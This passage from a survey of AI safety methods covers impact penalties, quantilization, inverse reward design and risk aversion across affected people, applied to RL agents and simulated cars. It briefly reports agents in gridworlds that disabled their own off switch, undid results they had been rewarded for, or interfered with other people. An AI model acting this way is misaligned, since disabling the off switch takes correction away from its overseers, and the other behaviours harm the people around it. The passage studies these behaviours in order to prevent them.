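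The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent penalized for any distance from that state would also resist natural changes and other people's actions. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this behavior, which they call interference, in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt before the diner gets it.

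One can instead compare the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. That removes the reason to take the sushi, but it can lead the agent to undo what it was rewarded for. In another gridworld, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

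Their preferred baseline, stepwise inaction, is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The penalty then applies to each change once, when the agent makes it, and the agent gains nothing by undoing the change later.

The deviation measure matters as well. A penalty for being unable to get back to the baseline reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability averages over all possible states instead:

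d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where S is the set of states, |S| is their number, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. R is 1 if the agent is already at x and 0 if it can never get there. In the discounted version, R also shrinks with each step the agent needs. In the undiscounted version, every state that the agent can surely reach counts as 1.

Suppose there are three gardens, each either intact or wrecked, and the courier can wreck a garden but not repair one. At first it can bring about all eight combinations. After it wrecks one garden, only four remain reachable, so the undiscounted penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. If it wrecked all three at once, only one combination would remain and the penalty would be 7/8. With the stepwise baseline, wrecking them one at a time incurs penalties of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The penalty halves with each further garden,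 although each owner loses just as much.

Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines in these two gridworlds and in the box world described earlier. The table gives the results for discounted relative reachability.

| Baseline | Sushi reaches the diner | Vase stays safe | Box stays out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction since the start | Yes | No | Yes |
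| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The undiscounted version passes the vase test even with the baseline of inaction since the start, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty. However, these results depend on tuning. For every penalty in every gridworld, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on the gridworld's hidden performance function. A designer who had such a function could use it as the reward.

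*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) also illustrates a weakness of the stepwise baseline, using an agent that leaves a house to go to a store. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. A penalty that counts future effects penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to close the door. The paper therefore recommends comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start.

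But that brings back the incentive for offsetting. Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both return the world to how it would have been without the agent. People want the agent to do only the first, and no choice of baseline contains that information.

It can also be unclear what doing nothing means. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so under the stepwise baseline an AI driver would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

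### Other goals and future tasks

Attainable utility preservation looks at the agent's ability to achieve various goals instead of its ability to reach states. In the version that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used, the agent's reward for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) − (λ/N) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where R is the task reward, N is the number of auxiliary goals, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect on goal i if it started with action a, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues reason that an agent which preserves its ability to pursue many different goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers really have in mind.

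The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. In one of the 2018 gridworlds, the agent could disable its own off switch. When the baseline was inaction since the start, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. But a penalty on gains also discourages improvements. For example, a courier would be penalized for clearing a fallen branch from a path.

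The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues starts from the idea that side effects matter because we may want the agent to do something else afterward. Nobody can put flowers in a broken vase. If the world has no random element, an agent that finishes its task receives a bonus of

β Σᵢ F(i) γ^max(nᵢ, nᵢ′),

where F(i) is the probability of future task i, γ is the discount factor, nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need for that task, and nᵢ′ is the number that a reference agent would need if it had done nothing so far. Smaller amounts of the bonus arrive during the task. Once the diner has eaten the sushi in the reference agent's world, nᵢ′ is infinite for any task that needs the dish, so taking the sushi gains the agent nothing. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, without randomness, no behavior earns more of this bonus than doing nothing does. The incentives are the same as for relative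 reachability with the same baseline.

Their tests included a version of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent collects coins and can reach them faster by pushing boxes into places where the boxes get stuck. The table gives the average number of unwanted events per run.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Sokoban, 2 boxes | Sokoban, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
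| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

This time the researchers set β without using the hidden function. They chose the highest value at which the agent still completed its task. The neural network made the largest puzzle feasible and prevented about two-thirds of the side effects there.

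### Change is not harm

Amodei and colleagues use side effects as a proxy for harm to others, which works well for vases and gardens but badly for the pedestrian on the footpath.

If the courier's description of the world includes the pedestrian's health, a lasting injury rules out some future states, so relative reachability penalizes it. But a cracked paving slab that the courier can't repair rules out just as many. The footpath returns 1 more than the side street and causes an injury on 2% of trips, so the courier avoids it only if the penalty for an injury is more than 50. Every cracked slab would then carry the same penalty. A courier that cracked one on each trip would do better to stay in the depot, even though nobody minds the cracks very much.

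The penalty is too low for temporary harm. A broken arm that heals in two months, or a night's sleep lost to a noisy robot, may leave every later state reachable, so the undiscounted version assigns it no penalty.

Attainable utility preservation is also limited because it measures what the robot can still do, not what the pedestrian can. The robot can deliver parcels just as well after injuring the pedestrian and driving on. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary goals don't reflect. A penalty based on future tasks has the same gap unless some of those tasks depend on the pedestrian's health.

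Designers could correct this by giving more weight to the states and tasks that people care about. The papers on relative reachability and future tasks both suggest learning such weights from human feedback. The penalties would then match harm more closely, but people would again have to provide information about what matters, which these methods were meant to avoid.

### SafeLife and later tests

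In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a much larger test from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. A small disturbance can spread far. The agent earns reward for tasks such as building patterns or removing red cells, and a separate score measures how much it disturbs the green cells, which the reward ignores. At the time, Wainwright and Eckersley thought that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could apply them to worlds this large and changeable.

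Turner and colleagues applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife the following year, using a single auxiliary goal. They let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress its observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The table compares their agent with plain PPO and describes a third agent that was penalized for every difference from the starting state.

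| Task | Side effects, compared with PPO | Reward, compared with PPO | Agent penalized for any difference from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward |

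In the first three tasks, little changes unless the agent changes it, so the simple penalty works well against side effects. Attainable utility preservation has its clearest advantage in the last task, which is the most like a real street. The result is promising, but Turner and colleagues could not explain why one auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight. The penalty's weight also mattered a great deal. At five times the default, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels used for training.

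SafeLife's score compares the green cells with how they would have developed without the agent. Because it measures change, a good score doesn't show that a method can tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent meant to work across tasks, much as Amodei and colleagues had proposed. Somebody still has to supply the signal, which here covers only damage to the patterns that SafeLife tracks.

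Recent work moves from measuring change toward judging whether it is harmful. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalizes only effects that the agent's own value estimates rate as negative. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of evaluators. Their method substantially reduced ethical violations in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games, without losing reward. The penalty adds up how much each evaluator's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious default, so crossing a garden adds nothing if none of the scores take gardens into account.

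### Staying close to a trusted policy

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, limits harm without measuring change. The agent starts from a trusted policy, such as the choices of human couriers. It ranks actions by expected return, keeps the top actions that together make up a fraction q of the trusted policy's choices, and picks one of them at random, in the same proportions as the trusted policy.

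Let b(a) be the probability that the trusted policy takes action a, and π(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Keeping only a fraction q of the choices multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q, so π(a) ≤ b(a)/q. If C(a) is the harm from action a, and harm is never negative, then

E_π(C) = Σ π(a)C(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ b(a)C(a) = E_b(C)/q.

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the trusted policy's, or ten times at q = 0.1. The proof works for every possible C, so nobody has to write the harm down or even think of it. Quantilization is also the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way, according to *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked.

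The limit on π(a) is the same as the limit on the imaginary opponent in the worst-case form of CVaR, so the quantilizer's expected harm can't exceed the average of the worst fraction q of the trusted policy's harms.

Suppose only the side street and the garden shortcut are open, and human couriers cross a garden on one trip in 1,000, for an expected harm of 0.05 per trip. A courier that maximizes its return crosses a garden on every trip, for a harm of 50 per trip. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 crosses a garden on 1% of trips, for an expected harm of 0.5 per trip.

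The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted policy is. If human couriers crossed gardens on a tenth of their trips, the same quantilizer would cross one every time. The guarantee gives little protection against harm that people do routinely, such as making noise or polluting the air. Disasters have to be extremely rare under the trusted policy, because the quantilizer may make them ten times as likely.

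The bound also depends on harm never being negative. Suppose human couriers do 50 units of harm on a tenth of trips and 50 units of good on another tenth, so the average harm is zero. If the harmful trips earn the most, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes only those and does 50 units of harm per trip, although the formula would give a bound of zero.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. If the courier quantilizes ten successive choices separately at q = 0.1, a particular sequence can become up to 10 billion times as likely as under the trusted policy. This matters for harms that require a series of unusual actions. MIRI reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the method to sequential decisions and shows that finding the policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

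Unlike an impact penalty, quantilization limits harm itself, including injuries that heal. But Krakovna and colleagues object in the 2020 paper that a quantilizer still sometimes takes harmful actions.

### Risk aversion over possible rewards

Inverse reward design treats the reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers write rewards that produce good behavior in the environments they have in mind. Let r be the reward the designer wrote and r* the true one. The probability that the designer writes r is then proportional to

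exp(β · V(r, r*)),

where V(r, r*) is the true reward that an agent would earn on average by optimizing r in the training environment, and β reflects how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives a probability for each candidate true reward. Candidates that would have led to the same behavior in training remain about equally likely.

The agent then plans cautiously across the candidates. It draws a sample of them and chooses the path ξ that does best under the least favorable one:

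choose ξ to maximize min over i of rᵢ(ξ),

where rᵢ(ξ) is the reward of the path under candidate i.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a robot whose designer had thought only of dirt, grass and the target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the test map was lava. A robot that optimized the written reward as given often drove through the lava. The cautious robot usually went around it, because training gave no information about lava and some of the robot's candidate reward functions therefore penalized it heavily. The cautious robot also avoided lava when it had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each patch of ground. The method worked less well when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that sometimes misidentified lava as the target.

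The indifference result doesn't apply here because the agent is unsure which reward function is right, so a cautious agent can account for a harm that the written reward omits. Suppose the garden shortcut returns 8, the side street returns 7, and no other route is open. The courier gives probability p to a reward that subtracts 50 for a wrecked garden, and the remaining probability to one that ignores gardens. The shortcut's expected value is 8 − 50p, so a risk-neutral courier avoids it if p is above 2%. A courier that maximizes CVaR at 10% over the candidate rewards treats the garden penalty as up to ten times as likely, so it avoids the shortcut if p is above 0.2%.

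If no candidate includes gardens, p is 0, and multiplying it by ten still gives 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that their method needs a candidate that reasonably approximates the true reward. Meeting that requirement is still easier for the designer than listing harms. The designer never had to name lava, because the robot's sensors could distinguish it from dirt and grass. But a robot with no microphone might have no candidate that distinguishes a quiet route from a noisy one.

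Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, since adding a constant to one candidate's rewards can change which candidate looks worst. The best results came from treating the robot's typical experience in training as zero, which makes it favor familiar ground. This caution makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would steer clear of a giant pot of gold. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) likewise prefers actions whose rewards vary little across the sampled candidates.

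Of the methods here, inverse reward design comes closest to estimating what people want, but it estimates only what the designer wants. It also assumes that the written reward works well in the training environment. If the designer tested the courier on a footpath full of pedestrians and still left injuries out of the reward, the method would treat the omission as evidence that injuries don't matter. It therefore handles the footpath worse than a garden the designer never thought of. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that agents will need to ask their designers follow-up questions, and one question about pedestrians would be enough here.

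## Risk aversion over the outcomes of everyone affected

Inverse reward design makes an agent cautious about what its designer may have meant. A more direct proposal is to make it cautious about what happens to people. The designer defines an outcome for each affected party and applies the risk measure to those outcomes rather than only to the agent's return. An affected party is any person or group whose outcome the agent's actions change, including the agent's owner.

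In the courier example, the owner receives the return from the delivery, and a pedestrian loses 200 if the robot injures them. If the courier adds the owner's return to the pedestrian's loss and maximizes the CVaR of the sum at 10%, the footpath scores −32, the main road 0 and the side street 7, so it takes the side street and injures nobody. A charge of 200 per injury gives the same scores. When more people are involved, "the risk of everyone's outcomes" can have several meanings, which can lead to opposite choices.

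### Three ways to combine people and risk

Let X₁ to Xₙ be the outcomes of n parties, and let ρ be a risk measure on which higher scores are better. The designer could have the agent maximize any of the following:

- the risk of the total, ρ(X₁ + … + Xₙ)
- the sum of each party's risk, ρ(X₁) + … + ρ(Xₙ)
- the position of the worst-off party, the smallest of ρ(X₁), …, ρ(Xₙ)

If ρ is the mean, the score of the total return always equals the sum of the parties' separate scores. With CVaR the two can differ, because one party's gain can offset another's loss within the total. Suppose that whenever a traffic jam on the main road leaves the courier with 0 instead of 10, a rival on a bicycle gets the job and earns 10. The total on the main road is then 10 on every trip, so its CVaR is 10. But the courier and the rival each average 0 over their own worst tenth of trips, so the sum of their scores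 is 0. The side street scores 7, so an agent that scores the total takes the main road, while one that adds up separate scores takes the side street. For CVaR, the sum is never higher than the score of the total.

The worst-off rule has a different weakness. In the original example, pedestrians have a CVaR of 0 on both the main road and the side street, while the owner's CVaR is 0 on one and 7 on the other. The worst-off party's CVaR is 0 on both routes, so the rule cannot choose between them. It does reject the footpath, where an injured pedestrian's CVaR is −40.

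### One expected death among 100 people

An example with 100 people shows how much the rules differ. In option A, each person faces an independent 1% risk of death. In option B, there is a 1% chance that all 100 die together and a 99% chance that nobody does. In option C, one named person dies for certain and the other 99 are safe. For a fleet of courier robots, option A resembles ordinary accidents, and option B resembles a software fault that every robot shares.

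The expected number of deaths is 1 in each option. The variance is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99 in A, 0.01 × 100² − 1² = 99 in B, and 0 in C. In the table, lower numbers are better.

| What the rule counts | A | B | C | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 | All equal |
| Variance of deaths | 0.99 | 99 | 0 | C, A, B |
| Average deaths in the worst 1% of cases | about 4.4 | 100 | 1 | C, A, B |
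| Sum of each person's risk (CVaR at 10%) | 10 | 10 | 1 | C, then A and B equal |
| Highest risk to any one person (CVaR at 10%) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | A and B equal, then C |
| Chance that somebody dies | 63% | 1% | 100% | B, A, C |

Risk aversion over the total ranks C first, because the death in C is certain and so the total does not vary. Rules that assess each person's risk separately rank A and B equally, since everyone faces the same 1% risk in both.

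Adding up each person's risk ranks C best. CVaR at 10% treats each 1% chance of death in A and B as a 10% chance, which adds up to 10 deaths. In C nobody faces any uncertainty, so the named person's death counts once. A designer who chose this rule to protect individuals would have built an agent that sacrifices one of them. Only the rule based on the highest individual risk ranks C worst because C sacrifices one person.

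### Consent and fairness

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 supports treating the three options alike. Suppose that each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, that society's ranking also follows expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Harsanyi proved that society must then maximize

W = a₁E(u₁) + … + aₙE(uₙ),

where E(uᵢ) is person i's expected utility and aᵢ is that person's weight. Each person's own caution is already part of their utility function, which leaves no room for a further risk measure over the total. If everyone has the same weight and loses equally by dying, A, B and C tie.

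The condition about indifference is hard to give up. Suppose a repair cuts the chance of the shared disaster in B from 1% to 0.99%. All 100 people are now safer in B than in A. But a rule that adds k times the variance to the expected deaths still picks A if k is above about 0.0001, so even a very slight aversion to variance leads to the option that is more dangerous for everyone. A hundred deaths at once may destroy a community and so do more than a hundred times the harm of one death. That is a good reason to include the survivors' losses among the outcomes, but it does not show that the spread of the total matters in itself.

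Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967 on grounds of fairness. Suppose a variant of C uses a fair lottery to pick the one person who dies. Harsanyi's formula gives the lottery the same score as the death of a named person, since the utilities add up to the same total. Diamond thought the lottery was better because it gives everyone an equal chance of surviving. He concluded that society's ranking need not follow expected utility, even if each individual's does.

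Harsanyi answered in 1975 that people who decide for others are still bound by the axioms of rational choice. Karni was more conciliatory in *Social welfare functions and fairness* (1996), arguing that if the description of an outcome includes how fairly it came about, a sum of utilities can favor the lottery to the extent that the people involved care about fair procedures. A designer would then have to find out how much they care.

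A preference for lotteries also creates a problem of timing. Once the lottery has picked somebody, the situation looks just like C, so an agent with this preference seems to have reason to draw again. In 1989 Mark Machina answered a similar puzzle about a mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat. She can refuse a second toss because the loser has already had a fair chance. An agent can reason this way only if its description of the current situation includes a record of past lotteries.

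### Equity against catastrophe

Ralph Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) shows that a wish for equal risks conflicts with a wish to avoid catastrophes. It proves that any utility function that depends only on the number of deaths and favors a more equal spread of individual risks must be risk-prone. It also notes that two common indicators, expected deaths and average risk per person, do nothing to promote equity.

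A case with two people shows why favoring equality leads to risk-seeking. If one is sure to die and the other is safe, there is exactly one death. If each instead has an independent 50% risk, there is a 25% chance of no deaths, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. Equalizing the risks keeps the expected number of deaths at 1 but makes the actual number more variable. A function of the number of deaths can therefore favor equality only by favoring variability. For the 100 people, such a function would rank A above C, as intended, but it would also rank the shared disaster in B above both.

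Keeney (1980), in *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, notes that in large projects such as power plants, a small group often bears the risk while a different group gets the benefits. The risk and benefits are split the same way in the footpath example.

A 1982 technical note with the same main title, *Equity and Public Risk*, tested which wish is stronger. Respondents chose between the certain loss of one life in a population and an independent risk to each member with the same expected loss. The results suggest that most people are averse to catastrophe rather than inclined toward equity. But as in Diamond's lottery, the person who would die was not yet identified. Respondents could choose the certain death without singling anybody out, so the results don't show that they would accept C.

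One way to reduce the conflict is to rank options by more than the number of deaths. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985) distinguishes equity in the process, before anyone knows who will die, from equity in the eventual deaths, and combines both with loss of life in one utility model. The lottery meets the first standard but not the second. Some choices remain unavoidable, however, because plausible axioms for ranking patterns of deaths cannot all hold at once. *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation* (1989) identifies the largest sets of these axioms that are consistent.

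Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 to assess inequality within each possible final outcome before averaging over the outcomes. His method assigns each outcome an equally distributed equivalent, the level of well-being that would be just as good if everybody had it. For example, suppose a survivor has well-being 1, a victim has 0, and society values the square root of each person's well-being. If a share s of people survive, the equivalent is s². C scores 0.99² = 0.9801, A about 0.9802, and B 0.99. B scores highest because everyone fares equally in each of its two possible outcomes.

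This rule can also conflict with everyone's preferences. It ranks a 1.5% chance of a disaster that kills all 100 people, which scores 0.985, above the lottery in which exactly one person dies, although each person's risk is lower in the lottery. Fleurbaey's defense is that everyone accepts the lottery only because nobody knows who the victim will be, whereas society knows in advance that there will be one. This explains why unanimous preferences might not be decisive, but the defense is hard to accept when following the rule raises each person's risk of death from 1% to 1.5%.

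A designer who wants A and B to tie and C to come last could also use ex ante prioritarianism, one of the rules that Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2012) compare. It takes each person's expected well-being, applies a function that gives extra weight to people at low levels, and adds up the results. If that function is the square root, A and B each score about 99.5 and C scores 99. Unlike the sum of separate CVaRs, this rule protects the named person. It also ranks Diamond's lottery above C, so it requires the same memory of past draws.

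### Rewards that include other people's prospects

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) turns several of these ideas into rewards for a learning agent. Unlike reachability and attainable-utility penalties, these rewards depend on what other people will be able to achieve after the agent has finished.

The agent first acts alone. When it reaches a final state s′, others take over and follow fixed habits. The agent has a set of possible value functions V, each giving the total reward that somebody could expect from then on, and a probability P(V) for each. These functions may belong to different people or represent different guesses about one person. At every step the agent receives its task reward multiplied by α₁, and at the last step it also receives

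γα₂F(s′),

where γ is the discount factor. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the agent cares only about its own task. They propose several forms of F:

| Version | F(s′) | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | Σ P(V)V(s′) | Good prospects for others on average |
| Worst case | The lowest V(s′) that has nonzero probability | Good prospects under the least favorable value function |
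| No negative change | Σ P(V) min(V(s′), V(s₀)) | Leaving others no worse off than in the starting state s₀ |

When the agent can tell people apart, each person i gets a separate coefficient αᵢ. The designer can add up everyone's weighted prospects or use the worst-off version, in which the final reward is

γ × the smallest αᵢE(Vᵢ),

where E(Vᵢ) is person i's expected value in the final state.

The worst-case version protects people when the agent is unsure what they want, but it doesn't make the agent averse to the risk of rare harm. For the courier, the lowest value is −200 on the 2% of footpath trips that end in an injury and 0 on the rest. The courier still maximizes its average reward, so injuries lower that average by 4 per trip, as they would for a risk-neutral agent. To be cautious about rare injuries, the courier would also have to apply CVaR or a similar risk measure to the combined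 reward.

The coefficients in the worst-off version can also backfire. Suppose two people's prospects are worth 10 and 12. With equal coefficients, the agent tries to help the first person. If the designer doubles that person's coefficient to help them more, their weighted prospects become 20, and the agent tries to help the second person instead. A larger coefficient has the intended effect only when values are negative, as when every step subtracts a point.

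Rewarding an agent at the end can also give it a reason never to finish. A courier that expects a penalty for the state it leaves the street in could keep driving to postpone that penalty. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy finishes if there is no discounting, every step carries a penalty, and some policy is certain to finish.

They tested the rewards in small grid worlds. In one, two agents each need wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory in order to build a box. When they work at the same time, the results depend on how much the first agent cares about the second:

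| Caring coefficient for the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

An uncaring agent leaves with the key. It would lose 1 point by returning it but save the other agent 90, so a caring coefficient just above 1/90 is enough to make it return the key. With a coefficient above 1, the first agent lets the other use the key first, losing 8 points itself and gaining the other agent 8. When the agents work one after the other, a very caring agent also carries extra materials to the factory, although its successor could do so for the same or a smaller loss of points.

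In another grid world, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden, whose owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through. The learning agent crosses the garden if its coefficient for the owner is 0 and goes around if the coefficient is 1. If the coefficient is 10, the agent also gives up 50 points to build a fence that keeps a third agent out. With everyone weighted equally, the group loses at least 30 more points from the fence than it would have lost from the trampling, so too much concern for one party can make the group worse off.

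A third test shows how the versions of F differ. The agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for one of several others, who enter at different places. Under the expected version, the agent puts the doll near most of them. Under the worst-case version, the agent minimizes the distance for whoever is furthest away. Under the version that penalizes only negative change, the agent leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make one of the others worse off.

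The generalized Gini rule is a compromise between the sum and the worst-off rule. It gives more weight to people with lower expected returns. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) suggest it in a follow-up, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, where they also suggest having the members of each group vote on a shared value function.

### Estimating other people's outcomes by swapping places

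*Be Considerate* assumes that the agent already has value functions for other people. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had an agent estimate them from its own experience. The agent imagines that it and another party have switched places, and predicts how much reward it would then receive. It trains on a weighted average of the two predictions,

β × its own value + (1 − β) × the other's estimated value,

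where β measures selfishness.

In the main test, a robot shares a room with a cat, and either can harm the other in a collision. The robot earns a point for every step it survives, and its reward includes no penalty for harming the cat. Less selfish robots harmed fewer cats, but they learned more slowly and survived for less time on average, because a harmed cat leaves the room, which removes the only danger to the robot. They eventually learned to survive without harming the cat.

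The method requires no list of harms, but it assumes that others suffer from the same things as the agent. A courier that lost 20 in a collision would put a pedestrian's loss at about 20 instead of 200, and a sturdier courier would put it even lower. The robot in the experiment also needed to know what the cat could see even when the cat was out of view, and a real robot could not know that.

### Cars that count other people's risk

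In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) tested larger versions of the idea on simulated cars. They compared three planners. The egoistic planner minimizes the risk to its own car, the altruistic planner minimizes the risk to other road users, and the collective planner minimizes the average of the two. Risk here means the expected severity of a collision. Each planner is also designed to keep the car close to a given path and speed.

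Two road users in the same encounter can face different risks. A cyclist hit by a car suffers more than the people inside it, and a driver who can't see an overtaking car in their blind spot is less able to predict its movements than the overtaking driver is to predict theirs. The planner therefore estimates how uncertain others are about its next move.

The team ran 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 recorded on a US highway. They ran each one once with the egoistic car and three times with each of the other two cars, at low, moderate and high uncertainty about the car's movements. Compared with the egoistic car, the collective car cut the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised its own by 7.5% to 8.7%. The combined risk was equal or lower on every measure they used.

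Pure altruism did worst overall. It put the car at considerable risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did. Altruistic cars were also slower, covering 2% to 11% less distance than egoistic ones at T-junctions, while collective cars covered about 1% less. In one of these scenarios, the egoistic car turned ahead of the traffic while the other two waited. The collective car sometimes drove more boldly when others could predict it well, for example by accelerating into a narrow gap while merging.

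The result is good evidence that counting others can require little sacrifice, but it does not concern risk aversion in the sense used here, because severity enters only as an expected value. In the merging and highway scenarios, the combined risk also varied more from run to run with the collective car than with the egoistic one, except at high uncertainty. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car.

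Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, combined several rules for sharing risk in one planner. At each step, it generates many possible paths and sets aside those above a maximum acceptable risk, unless no others are left. It then compares the remaining paths on comfort, progress and a risk cost that includes

w_B × mean(Rᵢ) + w_E × mean|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| + w_M × (max Hᵢ)^γ,

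where Rᵢ is the probability of a collision for road user i multiplied by the harm, Hᵢ is the harm alone, γ here is an exponent of at least 1, and the w's are weights. The terms stand for low overall risk, equal risk, and protection for whoever could suffer the greatest harm, however unlikely. A further term reduces the weight on people who are themselves responsible for the danger, for instance because they break traffic rules.

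Applied to the 100 people, this formula ranks A and B equally and C last. In all three options, the average risk is 1% and the greatest possible harm is death, but the average difference between two people's risks is 2% in C and 0 in A and B.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran 2,000 scenarios with equal weights and no responsibility term, comparing their ethical planner with a selfish one and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car's own risks were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, while other people's were clearly lower under the ethical one. Pedestrians and cyclists benefited most. The simulated accidents gave weaker support, since the total harm to third parties was similar under both planners. However, there were few accidents, so this comparison is less informative than the one based on risk.

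*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticizes the planner's principles. As Tolksdorf and colleagues summarize the critique, some of the principles have been taken out of context, and some can directly oppose each other. The planner's formula contains such a conflict. Suppose one road user faces a risk of 1% and another a risk of 3%. The average is 2% and the difference is 2%, which add up to 4% with equal weights. If the car raised the first person's risk to 3%, the average would be 3% and the difference 0, for a total of 3%. Provided the greatest possible harm stayed the same, the planner would choose to raise the first person's risk, although this would make nobody safer.

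Tolksdorf and colleagues add that the planner overlooks differences in risk between the two sides of an encounter. That criticism is fair about uncertainty but not about severity. The harm formula that Geisslinger and colleagues use reflects severity by giving the lighter party in a collision a larger change in speed and by using a separate injury model for pedestrians and cyclists.

### Ethical and selfish modes in a learning agent

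In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) applied the same principles to reinforcement learning. Their agent earns reward for driving well, and the Lagrangian method enforces a budget on a separate risk cost. This cost consists of the three terms above in ethical mode, but covers only the risk to the car in selfish mode. They trained in 1,300 scenarios based on recorded traffic and tested in 75 new ones. The table also includes a standard agent with no risk cost.

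| Mode | Budget | Average risk to the car | Average risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |

Either kind of caution produced most of the benefit to others. Compared with the standard agent, selfish mode cut the risk to others by 61% to 75%, and ethical mode cut it by 75% to 82%. This is expected when losses are shared, as in collisions. The ethical car was also safer for itself at the two tighter budgets, but not at the loosest one.

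In every mode, including the selfish one, the reward subtracted 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The comparison therefore does not show what a car would do if its objective left out harm to others entirely.

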